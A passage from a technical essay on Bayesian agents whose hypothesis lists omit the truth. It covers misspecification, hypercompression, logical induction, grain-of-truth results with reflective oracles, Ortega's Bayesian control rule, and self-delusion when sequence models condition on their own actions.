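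Pareto optimality doesn't distinguish between policies in the class of all computable environments. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal there, even one that always pulls the same lever. Suppose a rival does better than a given policy in some environment. The two must then choose different actions at some history. A computable environment can lead both of them to that history, then give a reward of 1 forever to an agent that makes the first policy's choice and 0 forever to any other. The rival does worse in that environment, so it does not match or beat the first policy everywhere.

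The matching Bayesian result uses dogmatic priors. If an agent has a fixed lifetime, then for every deterministic policy there is a universal prior under which that policy is the only optimal one, as long as the agent keeps to it. With so large a class of environments, calling a policy Bayes-optimal for some prior therefore rules out no behaviour. A designer has to defend either the particular weights or a shorter list of environments.

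## What happens when no hypothesis is true?

The guarantee on an agent's predictions holds only if the true environment starts with positive weight. None of the axioms for preferences, bets or plausibilities requires this. An agent can rank its options consistently, avoid every Dutch book and update by Bayes' rule, and still be wrong for as long as it runs if it gives the true environment zero weight. Bayes' rule never raises a weight of zero. Statisticians call a model misspecified when the truth is not among its hypotheses.

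### A fair lever and two false hypotheses

Suppose lever 1 pays with probability 1/2, but the agent considers only hypotheses A and B, under which it pays with probability 3/4 and 1/4 respectively. The agent starts with even weights and pulls lever 1 every time. Its first prediction, a 1/2 chance of a win, is correct, but learning from the results then makes its predictions worse.

Each win multiplies the odds on A against B by 3, and each loss divides them by 3. The logarithm of the odds therefore follows a fair random walk with steps of ln 3, and its typical distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of pulls. When wins and losses differ by at least four, A or B has a weight of at least 81/82, or nearly 99 per cent. The chance that the agent is this confident in one of the two is 76 per cent after 100 pulls and 98 per cent after 10,000. After 10,000 pulls, wins and losses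 differ by about 80 on average, and a difference of 80 means odds of roughly 10³⁸ to 1.

The walk also returns to zero infinitely often, so the agent keeps switching which hypothesis it favors, although the average wait between returns is infinite. While it is confident in A, it would pay about 0.74 for a unit bet that is worth 0.50. It will lose on average from such bets, though nobody can use them to guarantee it a loss. Its squared prediction error is close to 1/8 on most pulls, so the total grows without limit. If A had been true, the expected total would have stayed below 0.69.

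The agent's weights don't show that A and B are both false, because Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with each other. Someone who looked at the record of pulls could see it at once. If A or B were true, the chance of between 45 and 55 wins in 100 pulls would be less than 1 in 10,000, compared with 73 per cent for a fair lever.

### The closest hypothesis wins

In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk proved a general result about misspecified models. With independent observations from a fixed source, and under some conditions on the candidates, the weights gather on the candidates closest to the truth in relative entropy, which is another name for the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

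$$D(Q\,\|\,P_\theta)=\sum_o Q(o)\,\ln\frac{Q(o)}{P_\theta(o)}.$$

Each observation changes the log-odds of A against B by the logarithm of the ratio of A's probability for that observation to B's. On average, this change is B's relative entropy from the truth minus A's. If lever 1 pays with probability 0.6, the relative entropies are 0.274 for B and 0.054 for A, so the log-odds rise by an average of 0.22 per pull and the agent becomes certain of A. It then overestimates the chance of a win by 0.15 forever. If the true chance is 1/2, A and B are equally close to the truth, so the average change is zero and the log-odds follow a random walk.

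*When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2024) describes similar behaviour in published work in economics and neuroscience, where a moderate change in the data could move nearly all the weight to a different model. Overconfidence is likely when the candidates are very flexible, underestimate how much the data vary, or approximate the truth in very different ways, as A and B do.

Part of the convergence theorem still holds, because its key step works for any candidate, true or not. A prediction's log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The mixture's total log loss exceeds that of the best candidate by at most $\ln(1/w)$, where $w$ is that candidate's weight. But even the best candidate may predict poorly. On the fair lever, A and B each have an average log loss per pull that is 0.144 higher than the true probabilities would give.

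Low log loss can also be the wrong aim, because relative entropy counts every prediction error, whether or not it matters to the agent. Suppose a lever wins half the time, and each pull also lights a lamp that is red 90 per cent of the time. One candidate is right about the payoff but gives red a probability of 1/2. Another is right about the lamp but gives a win a probability of 3/4. The relative entropy from the truth is 0.368 for the first and 0.144 for the second, so the weight concentrates on the candidate that is wrong about the payoff.

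Even a mixture over all computable hypotheses can be misled by the parts of its data that it cannot model. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, discuss a sequence of bits in which every second bit repeats the one before and the other bits follow no computable rule. Solomonoff's predictor never becomes permanently confident about the repeats. Rescaling its probabilities to add up to 1 at each step fixes this, but Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the fix works when the predictable part is itself random.

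### A good mixture of bad hypotheses

*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2017) shows that a designer who includes one good approximation can still wait a very long time for the eventual safety that Berk's theorem suggests.

The experiments used linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of other numbers called covariates. The main experiment had 50 covariates, but only the first four affected the outcome, each with a coefficient of 0.1. The agent's candidates used the first $p$ covariates, for every $p$ from 0 to 50, with the same noise variance at every data point. In one version of the experiment, the noise variance was constant, at 1/40. In the other, a fair coin toss decided whether a point had every covariate and the outcome exactly zero, or had noise with a variance of 1/20. The average variance was still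 1/40, and the candidate with the correct four coefficients was still the closest to the true distribution in relative entropy.

Each comparison averaged 30 runs. With the correct noise model, the Bayesian method found the four covariates and predicted well. With the wrong one, it shifted weight to candidates with more and more covariates, predicted badly and underestimated its errors. It recovered at very large sample sizes, but needed much more data with 100 covariates than with 50. With the correct noise model, the extra covariates made almost no difference.

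The points at zero cause the failure, even though they lie exactly on the line that the method should find. No single candidate can describe noise that disappears at one place, but a mixture of many complicated candidates can. Its members agree at zero and disagree elsewhere, so their averaged prediction is narrow at zero and wide everywhere else, which matches the data. The mixture therefore had a lower log loss than the best single candidate, even though most of its weight was on candidates that were terrible individually. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression. In one run, after about 90 points, the mixture's lead was so large that its probability under the agent's own prior was below $e^{-30}$, or less than 1 in 10 trillion.

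Hypercompression is possible only if some average of the candidates is closer to the truth than every candidate. The fair lever meets this condition because an even average of A and B predicts it perfectly. Hypercompression is impossible if the list already contains every average of its candidates.

Grünwald and van Ommen call their example "evilly chosen", and they did not prove that the failure would be permanent with infinitely many covariates. Grünwald and John Langford had proved permanent failure for a more artificial problem. Milder versions of the experiment, in which the easy points had a little noise, produced a smaller version of the same effect.

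### A wrong model chooses its own data

In these experiments, the method's beliefs did not affect the data it received. An agent's beliefs, however, determine its actions, which determine the observations it gets. If the agent at the fair lever plans two pulls ahead and can switch to lever 2, it is certain to get stuck there eventually. This particular error doesn't reduce the agent's expected reward, because both levers pay with probability 1/2.

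Other errors do reduce the agent's payoff. Suppose that in environment E lever 1 pays with probability 0.4 and lever 2 with probability 0.6, and that in environment F these probabilities are swapped. In fact, both levers pay with probability 0.4. A third lever always pays 0.45.

The agent never pulls lever 3, because for any weights on E and F, one of the other levers has a predicted payoff of at least 0.5. When F is the more probable environment, the agent pulls lever 1. It loses more often than it wins, and each loss multiplies the odds on E by 1.5. E soon becomes more probable, and the agent moves to lever 2, where its losses shift the odds back toward F. The agent keeps switching between the two levers forever, expecting at least 0.5 on every pull and earning 0.4 on average.

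The agent keeps trying both levers, so the problem here isn't a lack of exploration. Each candidate is exactly right about one lever. If the agent pulled only lever 1, its weights would concentrate on E, but confidence in E makes it switch levers. Which candidate is closest to the truth depends on the policy, so Berk's theorem, which assumes a fixed source of data, gives no single answer. The agent's predictions about the results of the actions it takes also never become accurate, though they would if the truth were among the candidates.

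### Too much to compute

A designer may know that a list is too short and still be unable to afford a longer one. Ortega's figure for planning 60 cycles with two actions and two observations counts one evaluation for every history after which the agent must act:

$$1+4+4^2+\dots+4^{59}=\frac{4^{60}-1}{3}\approx4.4\times10^{35}.$$

A machine performing 10¹⁸ evaluations per second would need about 14 billion years. Ortega names this amount of computation as one of two major problems with the principle of maximising expected utility.

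The two-lever problem takes little computation because A and B are so simple. The agent needs to track only the cycle number and its wins minus losses on lever 1, and over 60 cycles there are just 3,600 combinations of the two. If the chance of winning could depend on the whole history, these two numbers would not be enough. Designers therefore have a strong reason to choose candidates in which most of the past has no effect on what happens next, even when they doubt that this is true of the real environment.

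In the second half of the thesis, Ortega changes the aim of planning instead. The agent starts with default probabilities for its choices, and moving away from them incurs a penalty proportional to the relative entropy between the new probabilities and the old. This gives a principled account of an agent that stops short of the best plan, but it doesn't add the environments missing from the mixture.

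### Hypotheses the agent cannot work out

Even if the true environment is on the list, the agent may be unable to use it. Suppose one candidate is that lever 1 wins whenever the next decimal digit of π is even, starting from the 10¹⁰⁰th digit. This candidate gives every win a probability of 0 or 1, but the agent can't compute the digits, so it doesn't know which and can't apply Bayes' rule.

This is the problem that betting arguments have with unproved theorems. The axioms assume that an agent knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs, a property called logical omniscience. Savage himself gave the example of someone asked to bet on a remote digit of π, who might have to spend more on calculating the digit than the prize is worth in order to obey the theory. In *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967), the philosopher Ian Hacking objected that learning a mathematical fact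 can reasonably change a person's probabilities, just as an observation can. He proposed weaker rules based on what the person knows to be impossible rather than on what logic rules out.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives a more detailed answer. Its algorithm sets prices for bets on mathematical statements and revises them as it finds proofs. The prices must not let any fast trading program make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. This relaxes the Dutch book condition, since a trader with enough computing time may still find a sure gain. Over time, the prices approach coherent probabilities. If a sequence of digits looks random to every fast test, the price of a bet that the next digit is 7 approaches 1/10 before anyone has calculated the digit.

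Logical induction shows that a computable reasoner can have sensible degrees of belief about mathematics. But the algorithm is far too slow to run, and its guarantees hold only in the long run. Its degrees of belief at any one time need not satisfy the rules of probability, so a designer can't insert them into the expected-utility formula and assume that the arguments for Bayesian planning still apply.

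### Other agents that learn

The environment may also contain agents as capable as the one trying to predict them. Suppose one agent, the hider, secretly decides before each round which of two levers will give a reward, and another agent, the puller, chooses a lever. The puller wins if it chooses the lever with the reward, and otherwise the hider wins, as in the game of matching pennies. To predict the hider, the puller needs a hypothesis about how the hider reasons. But the hider is reasoning about the puller, and if each simulates the other, neither calculation ends.

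In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a known game forever, observe each other's moves and act optimally on their beliefs. They showed that if each player gives positive prior probability to the strategies the others actually follow, play approaches an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could gain much by changing strategy alone. They called this condition on the priors a *grain of truth*. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses of players who believe their opponents' strategies belong to that class.

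Some small classes of strategies contain their own best responses. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better in any round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The strategies in the class cooperate until a set round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. A player who expects only such strategies does best to cooperate until a defection seems likely enough and then defect forever, which is also a strategy in the class.

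Adding tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, to the class breaks this property. After both players have defected, it may be worth cooperating once to see whether the other is playing tit-for-tat and will return to cooperation, but no strategy in the enlarged class does this.

John Nachbar proved that the difficulty is general. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, list four properties that no class can combine in games like matching pennies:

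- The players learn to predict each other.
- The class includes simple variants of its strategies, such as the same strategy with the actions renamed.
- For every random strategy in the class, there is a deterministic one that takes only actions to which the random one gives at least some fixed probability.
- Each player always has a nearly best response within the class.

In matching pennies, a puller who learns to predict a deterministic hider wins every round, so the hider should have played differently. The players can both predict well and play well only if they randomize. But a Bayes-optimal player has a reason to randomize only if both actions have exactly the same expected value, and Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed that tiny random changes to the payoffs remove such ties.

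Leike and colleagues solved the problem with a hypothetical device called a reflective oracle. A program can query it to find out whether another program, on a given input, outputs 1 with probability above $p$. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is higher than $p$ and no if it is lower, but may answer at random if the two are equal. The programs being evaluated can also query the oracle, so agents can use it to reason about each other without endless simulation.

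The random answers prevent a paradox. A program could ask the oracle whether its own output is more likely than not to be 1, and then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. A definite yes or no would then be false. If the oracle instead answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the oracle's rules allow a random answer in that case.

The class of policies that programs with the oracle can compute contains every computable policy and also the Bayes-optimal responses to beliefs about the class. To choose between two actions whose expected payoffs $V_1$ and $V_2$ lie between 0 and 1, an agent constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability $\tfrac12(V_1-V_2+1)$ and asks the oracle whether that probability is above 1/2. The answer identifies the better action. If the payoffs are equal, either answer is fine, and the oracle's random choice provides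 the mixed strategy required in matching pennies.

This avoids Nachbar's theorem because not every random policy in the class has a deterministic counterpart there. One random policy queries the oracle in round $t$ about what the $t$-th program on a list of all programs would do, then takes a different action. Every deterministic policy in the class is on the list, so each one differs from this policy in at least one round. Foster and Young's argument fails too, because it relies on adding arbitrary real numbers to the payoffs. Without them, only a countable class remains, and the oracle can arrange exact ties in it.

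Leike and colleagues also proved that some reflective oracle is limit-computable. This means a program can produce guesses that approach the oracle's answers, but nobody can tell how close the current guess is. In games that the players must also learn, Leike and colleagues proved convergence for Thompson sampling but not for Bayes-optimal players, who may explore too little. According to Wyeth and colleagues, this left Kalai and Lehrer's original problem without a full statement or proof, and their 2025 paper provides both. It proves that in any computable repeated game with known payoffs, Bayes-optimal players with suitable priors over the class come to play approximately like a Nash equilibrium. The paper also extends limit-computable oracles from two symbols to any finite number.

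These theorems show that agents of equal power can have correct hypotheses about each other, but they give much weaker support for assuming realizability in actual machines. They assume that all the players use the same oracle and have unlimited computing power. Wyeth and colleagues find the shared oracle hard to justify for people, though they suggest that members of a common culture might come close. AIXI has no oracle. Wyeth and Hutter point out that it is harder to compute than any environment on its own list, so no candidate on that list describes a world that contains another AIXI or explains AIXI's own actions.

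### Small worlds and longer lists

In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage proposed applying his theory to "small worlds", simplified descriptions that leave out distinctions the decision doesn't need. He never claimed that anyone could list every possible state of the world. A small world is satisfactory if a more detailed description would give the same probabilities for the small world's events.

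The two-lever example can be a good small world. Suppose a fuller description gives weight 1/4 to A, 1/4 to B and 1/2 to a fair lever. After one win on lever 1, the fuller agent assigns probability 9/16 to another win, instead of 5/8. But with two pulls, both agents start on lever 1 and switch after a loss, so omitting the fair-lever hypothesis doesn't change the plan.

For a longer task, leaving out the fair lever can matter a great deal. After 55 wins in 100 pulls, an agent with only A and B is almost certain of A and prefers lever 1 to a guaranteed 0.6. The fuller agent considers the fair lever more than 14,000 times as probable as A and takes the 0.6. A small world is therefore adequate only for particular decisions, and we can check whether it is by comparing it with a larger one. Savage admitted that he had no general criterion for choosing small worlds and thought the choice might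 always need judgement and experience. This is a sensible description of how people use decision theory, but it means abandoning the hope that consistency alone could justify an agent's probabilities.

A designer who can think of the missing hypothesis can limit the error by including it. With a weight of just 0.01 on the fair lever, the expected total squared error is at most ln 100, or about 4.6. An agent that is confident in A or B accumulates that much in 37 pulls. Spreading some weight over all possible chances of winning would cover every lever whose chance is fixed, but not one whose chance changes as it wears out.

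Longer lists of candidates are less reliable when the truth is still missing. In Grünwald and van Ommen's experiments, going from 50 to 100 covariates made the Bayesian method perform worse, since it had more ways to combine bad candidates into a good mixture. A designer who extends the list should ask which features of the environment the present candidates all get wrong. In these experiments, the useful addition was a candidate whose noise could vary from place to place.

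### Changing the weights another way

Another response is to learn more cautiously from each observation. Tempered updating raises the probability that a candidate gave the data to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1:

$$P_\eta(\theta\mid h_{\le t})\;\propto\;P(\theta)\,\prod_{\tau=1}^{t}P(o_\tau\mid\theta,h_{<\tau},a_\tau)^{\eta}.$$

With $\eta=1$ this is Bayes' rule, and with $\eta=0$ the agent never learns. Grünwald and van Ommen choose $\eta$ with a method called SafeBayes, which goes through the data in order for many values of $\eta$ and keeps the value with the lowest total loss. The loss at each step is the average loss of a candidate drawn at random according to the current weights, so a good mixture of bad candidates still scores badly. Ordinary Bayesian methods for choosing $\eta$ fail because they score the mixture instead.

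In the experiment with the wrong noise model, SafeBayes found the four covariates quickly. It needed about twice as many points as it did with the correct model, which is reasonable because half the points contained almost no information. With the correct model, it was only slightly worse than ordinary updating.

Tempering does not help with the fair lever. With $\eta=1/2$, the agent needs a difference of eight between wins and losses, instead of four, before it is nearly 99 per cent sure of A or B. The chance that it is this sure after 100 pulls falls from 76 to 48 per cent, but after 10,000 pulls it is still 94 per cent. SafeBayes is designed to find the best single candidate, and here both candidates are bad. Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge in their supplementary material that tempering cannot solve some misspecification problems.

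Stacking, which *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* mentions as related work, suits the fair lever better. It weights the candidates so that their averaged prediction would have done best on observations left out of the fitting. With wins on half the pulls, A and B each get weight 1/2, so the agent assigns a win the correct probability of 1/2. These weights are settings of a predictor rather than measures of how probable A and B are, and a designer who uses them no longer treats the candidates as hypotheses, one of which is true.

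The arguments for Bayes' rule also no longer apply to either method. After one win on lever 1, an agent with $\eta=1/2$ predicts another with probability 0.57, although its initial prices for called-off bets imply 0.625. A bookmaker who knows how the agent updates can exploit the difference. Grünwald and van Ommen prove that, for small enough $\eta$, tempered updating is the same as ordinary updating on a modified list that does contain the truth. But the modified candidates are defined using the true distribution, which the agent doesn't know, so it can't write them down or use them to set its prices. The designer has to decide whether protection from that bookmaker matters more than good predictions from a list that is probably wrong. If the machine never takes bets, the predictions matter more. A designer who trusts neither the list nor any way of weighting it can instead plan for the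 worst case over a set of probabilities.

### Adding a hypothesis later

Suppose the designer thinks of the hypothesis that the lever is fair only after 100 pulls with 50 wins. A and B each have weight 1/2, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine what weight the new hypothesis should get. In *"Reverse Bayesianism"* (2013), Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø derive a partial rule from axioms about preferences. When an agent becomes aware of new possibilities, the ratios between its old probabilities should stay the same. A and B therefore remain equally probable, but the rule doesn't determine how much of their weight should move to the new hypothesis.

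One way to set that weight is to choose the weight the fair lever should have had at the start and then apply Bayes' rule to the old data. The 100 results are about 1.8 million times as probable under the fair lever as under A or B. With a starting weight of 0.1, the odds would now be nearly 200,000 to 1 in favor of the fair lever over A and B together.

The danger is that a designer who has already seen the 100 results can write down a candidate that lists them in order, which fits them 2¹⁰⁰ times better than the fair lever. Simplicity weights help because they fix every candidate's starting weight before anyone thinks of the candidate. A program that contains 100 patternless results is about 100 bits longer than one for a fair lever, so its starting weight is about 2¹⁰⁰ times smaller, which cancels the advantage. The designer must still choose the reference machine in advance and count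 the program's length honestly.

A designer can acknowledge that the list may be incomplete by reserving some weight from the start for "none of the above". But Bayes' rule can't raise that weight when the listed candidates predict badly, because "none of the above" doesn't specify a probability of winning. The designer can still compare the record with the results the whole mixture allowed for, as with the 45 to 55 wins, and look for new hypotheses when the mismatch is extreme. The threshold for that search and the new hypotheses must come from outside the Bayesian input model.

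## What if the agent's own choices are part of what it is uncertain about?

So far, the agent has been uncertain only about its environment. Ortega assumes that nature settles the outcome before the reasoner uncovers it. This is harmless if the agent only watches, or if it follows a deterministic policy that it is certain of, because its observations then determine any actions it takes. But if the agent is uncertain about its own policy, part of the outcome doesn't exist until the agent produces it.

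Ortega wants such an agent because computing the Bayes-optimal policy takes far too long, but a designer often knows a good policy for each candidate environment taken alone. The designer can attach each policy to its candidate and let the agent find out which policy to use as it acts. Each candidate $\theta$ then supplies probabilities for the agent's next action, $P(a_t\mid\theta,h_{<t})$, as well as for the next observation.

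### A pull that proves too much

Suppose the designer builds the model from records of an expert who knows the environment. The expert pulls lever 1 with probability 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B. The agent starts with equal weights on A and B, so the model gives each lever a probability of 1/2. The agent picks at random and gets lever 1.

If the agent now applies Bayes' rule to its own choice, the weight on A rises from 1/2 to 0.9 and the predicted chance of a win rises from 1/2 to 0.7, even though the agent has observed nothing. The inference would be sound if the expert had pulled the lever, because the expert's choice depends on the environment, but the agent's random draw is independent of it.

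The result of the pull may not correct the mistake. Choosing lever 1 multiplies the odds on A by 9, and a loss divides them only by 3, so after a losing pull the agent gives A a weight of 3/4 instead of the correct 1/4. Choosing lever 2 misleads the agent in the other direction, because each pull divides the odds on A by 9. If B is true, about 40 per cent of such agents become permanently convinced that they are in A. They then pull lever 1 nine times out of ten and earn 0.275 per pull, while the expert earns 0.475.

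### Seeing and doing

The remedy is to treat the action as an intervention. An agent that sets a variable by its own choice learns about the effects of doing so, but nothing about the variable's usual causes. The weight on A therefore stays at 1/2 until the agent sees whether the lever gives a reward.

To define interventions, Ortega supplements the belief axioms with a second set, which describes a process that unfolds in a fixed order and settles one yes-or-no question at each step. A causal function gives the probability of each answer, given the complete path up to that step. Its values lie between 0 and 1, with 1 for an answer the path already implies and 0 for one it excludes, and the probabilities of the two answers add up to 1. The second set has no product rule because the function covers only the next step. Multiplying the function's values along each path gives the probabilities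 of whole outcomes, and Ortega proves that this determines exactly one belief function.

An intervention changes the causal function only at one step, where it gives the chosen answer a probability of 1 on every path where the question was still open. In the example, the process determines the environment, then the lever, then the payoff. Intervening to choose lever 1 replaces both of that lever's probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1, with 1. The choice is then equally likely in A and B, so under Bayes' rule it provides no evidence about which environment the agent is in.

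The effect of choosing a lever depends on the order of the steps, which the joint probabilities don't contain. If a machine instead moved the lever first and then let it determine the environment, producing A with probability 0.9 after lever 1 and 0.1 after lever 2, the joint probabilities of lever and environment would be the same as before, but choosing lever 1 would make A likely. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) uses a similar reversal to show that nobody can work out the effect of an intervention without knowing the causal structure.

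When the environment comes first, the corrected posterior is

$$P(\theta\mid \mathrm{do}(a_{\le t}),o_{\le t})\;\propto\;P(\theta)\prod_{\tau=1}^{t}P(o_\tau\mid\theta,h_{<\tau},a_\tau),$$

where "do" marks the actions as interventions. Conditioning on the actions would put an extra factor of $P(a_\tau\mid\theta,h_{<\tau})$ into the product for every cycle. The corrected formula contains only the probabilities of observations, and it is the update rule that Bayesian input models have used all along. If every candidate recommends the same policy, the extra factors cancel and the two formulas agree. Ortega concludes that this is why designers who maximise expected utility have been able to ignore causality.

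### The Bayesian control rule

With the corrected weights, the agent can choose its next action from a mixture of the attached policies:

$$P(a_t\mid \mathrm{do}(a_{<t}),o_{<t})=\sum_\theta P(\theta\mid \mathrm{do}(a_{<t}),o_{<t})\,P(a_t\mid\theta,h_{<t}).$$

Ortega calls this the Bayesian control rule. In practice it is Thompson sampling with a new draw in every cycle, but Ortega derives it from a principle instead of proposing it as a heuristic.

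Like other versions of Thompson sampling, the rule can have a lower expected payoff than the Bayes-optimal plan. Suppose the attached policies are "pull lever 1" for A and "pull lever 2" for B. With two pulls and equal weights, the rule's expected payoff is 65/64, compared with 68/64 for the Bayes-optimal plan.

Ortega proves that the rule's action probabilities converge to those of the right policy, but only under two strong conditions. One of them, bounded variation, limits how far the evidence for one candidate over another can deviate from its expected value. Even independent coin tosses violate this condition, because the deviation tends to grow with the number of tosses, so the theorem doesn't cover even a single lever. Hutter suggested to Ortega that the condition could probably be relaxed to let the deviation grow slowly.

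The other condition, consistency, requires that if a second candidate looks the same as the true one under the true one's policy, both have the same policy in the long run. The lever example violates this too. When B is true, its policy always pulls lever 2, which gives the same results under A and B, but A's policy pulls lever 1. The rule still succeeds because the agent keeps pulling lever 1 occasionally as long as A has any weight, and those pulls eventually show that A is false.

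In other problems the rule can be extremely slow. In one of Ortega's examples, a reward arrives only after $k$ consecutive presses of one button, and pressing the other button returns the agent to the start. The agent doesn't know which button is which. A Bayes-optimal agent presses one button $k$ times and then knows which it is. The control rule chooses either button with equal probability in every cycle until a reward arrives, because nothing changes the weights before then. With $k=20$, it needs about two million cycles on average. Keeping each draw for several cycles would help here, though Ortega notes that this can also fail if the environment changes over time.

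Simulations gave better results. Ortega compared three agents on machines with ten levers, over 1,000 runs of 1,000 pulls. An agent that usually pulled the best-looking lever and occasionally tried a random one was eventually pulling the best lever only about 60 per cent of the time. The agent using the control rule eventually did as well as the one using Gittins indices, a classical solution to lever problems. The Gittins agent earned more early on, but its indices took several hours to compute in advance.

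Ortega also suggests that uncertainty about one's own beliefs can raise expected utility. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 1/4 in case I and 3/4 in case II, and the cases have probabilities 1/4 and 3/4. An agent that averages over the cases expects heads with probability 5/8 and wins a bet on heads that often. Ortega compares this agent with one that "finds" itself believing in one case or the other, bets accordingly, and expects to win with probability 3/4. But the second agent wins that often only if its belief matches the actual case. If it draws its belief at random, with the same probabilities as the cases, the draw is an intervention and the agent wins with probability 9/16, which is worse than averaging.

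### Self-delusion in sequence models

The problem began to matter in practice when engineers started using large sequence models as agents. Such a model learns to predict the next item in records of people acting, and it acts by generating the item it predicts. Ortega and colleagues call the mistakes this causes self-delusions. In their simplest example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. A model trained on records of an expert who knows where the prize is will open a box at random and predict with certainty that the prize is inside.

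They also ran a model of an expert at a machine with five levers. The expert pulled the best lever with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The best lever paid with probability 3/4 and the others with probability 1/4. In three runs, the model conditioned on its own actions. In one of these, it chose the third lever in nineteen of twenty pulls, although the first was best and the third paid only five times. In another it settled on the second lever, and in the last it found the best one. In the three runs that treated actions as interventions, the model mostly pulled the best lever by the end. Six runs are too few to measure a failure rate, but the arithmetic explains the pattern. When the model conditions on its actions, each choice multiplies the odds that the chosen lever is best, relative to any other lever, by 6, and a loss divides them only by 3.

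In a conversation with a language model, the user's words are observations and the model's words are actions. Ortega and colleagues imagine a restaurant assistant that makes up a claim that cheeseburgers are on the menu, then treats its own sentence as evidence that the restaurant sells them. They expect this mistake to have little effect when the observations reveal the hidden facts anyway.

Their training method lets the model act while an expert, who knows the hidden facts, says what it would have done in the same situation. The method scores the model on the probability it gave to the expert's action, but the history continues with the model's own action. The model therefore learns to predict the expert without mistaking its own choices for the expert's. The expert must be available during training. Recordings aren't enough, because if the model picks lever 1 where the recorded expert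 picked lever 2, the recording doesn't show the reward lever 1 would have given. Switching to a different recording might change the environment halfway through. Ortega and colleagues left this problem open in 2021.

Later researchers addressed parts of this problem. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) gives an algorithm that needs only recordings of an expert. It trains a policy together with a model that infers the hidden variable. The agent then alternates between updating its belief about that variable and acting on it. The inference model has to be trained carefully, because training it directly on the recordings would teach it to infer the hidden variable from the expert's actions.

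*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) tested a different remedy in a padlock game. The model could learn the correct settings of the first ten levers, but the settings of the last five depended on something only the experts knew. Fine-tuning the model on its own play reduced its delusions, probably because it learned how often its guesses fail.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found a related effect in long tasks, where a language model makes more errors when its earlier errors are still in its context. Telling the model to check its work did not fully solve the problem, but keeping only the most recent turns in context helped. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), larger models are no less prone to this, but the effect disappears when models reason before answering. The effect may be a form of self-delusion, in which the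 model treats its own errors as evidence that the author of the text is careless. These experiments don't establish that explanation, because the tasks contain no hidden fact that an expert would have known.

### When an inclination is evidence

The delusion in the lever example comes from the numbers 0.9 and 0.1, which describe the expert and not the agent, rather than from conditioning itself. An agent that picks levers by its own random draw picks lever 1 equally often in A and in B. If its model of itself contained those equal probabilities, conditioning on the choice would leave the weights at 1/2. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) states more generally that conditioning and intervening give the same answer when the agent conditions on the full state and nothing unobserved affects both the action and the outcome.

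Sometimes an unobserved factor influences both the agent's choice and its outcome. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a problem devised by Elias Bareinboim and colleagues, in which a casino has two machines. Hidden factors influence both which machine a player feels like using and which machine is paying well. Players who follow their inclination win with probability 0.15. If a coin toss assigns the machine, they win with probability 0.30, whichever machine it is.

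Under a plain intervention model, the two machines are therefore equally good and there is nothing more to learn. But if players are drawn to each machine half the time, the figure of 0.30 must be the average of 0.15, for players who wanted the machine they got, and 0.45, for those who wanted the other one. The best policy is to notice which machine one is inclined to play and then play the other. The agent should therefore treat its inclination as evidence to condition on, and intervene only with the final choice.

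### An agent that predicts itself

Some theorists deliberately build a model of the agent's own behaviour into its design. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) defines an agent called Self-AIXI, which predicts its later actions instead of searching through all the possible ones, as AIXI does. It keeps one mixture over environments and another over policies it might be following. For each available action, it computes the expected reward of taking that action and then behaving as its policy mixture predicts. It takes the action with the highest expected reward, then updates its policy mixture on that action.

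The agent conditions on its own actions, but it avoids self-delusion because the two mixtures have independent weights. Conditioning on an action therefore changes its beliefs about its policy but not about its environment.

Self-AIXI plans only one step ahead and relies on its self-predictions for the rest, and these can mislead it. It values information only if it predicts that it will use that information. Suppose the weight on A is 9/20 and there are two pulls. The Bayes-optimal agent starts on lever 1 because of what the pull reveals. If Self-AIXI expects to choose its second lever by a coin toss, it gives that information no value. It then values starting on lever 1 at 0.9625 and starting on lever 2 at 0.9875, so it starts on lever 2.

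Catt and colleagues prove that the expected gap between Self-AIXI's value and AIXI's shrinks to zero over time. Their proof assumes that Self-AIXI's own policy is in its policy class, which is a version of the grain-of-truth problem. It also assumes that the agent is "sensible off-policy", meaning roughly that its shortfall from the best possible value isn't much larger after an action it would not normally take than on its usual path.

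This second assumption fails for an agent that sticks to lever 2 when trying lever 1 would be better. The agent learns to predict its own pulls of lever 2, but it never sees how it would respond to a win on lever 1, so if it expects to respond badly, nothing corrects that expectation. Catt and colleagues conjecture that only exotic classes of environments break the assumption, but the lever example suggests that a lopsided prior over policies can break it in a very simple class. In Catt and colleagues' experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI did better than an approximation of AIXI in three environments and equally well in two.

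### One distribution for actions and observations

A more direct way to put the agent inside its own model is to treat actions and observations as a single sequence and predict it with Solomonoff's mixture. Wyeth and Hutter call the agent that plans with these predictions joint AIXI. Its hypotheses gain weight when they predict the agent's actions well, even if they are no better at predicting the environment. Joint AIXI makes the same mistake as the agent that went from 1/2 to 0.9, but across every computable hypothesis.

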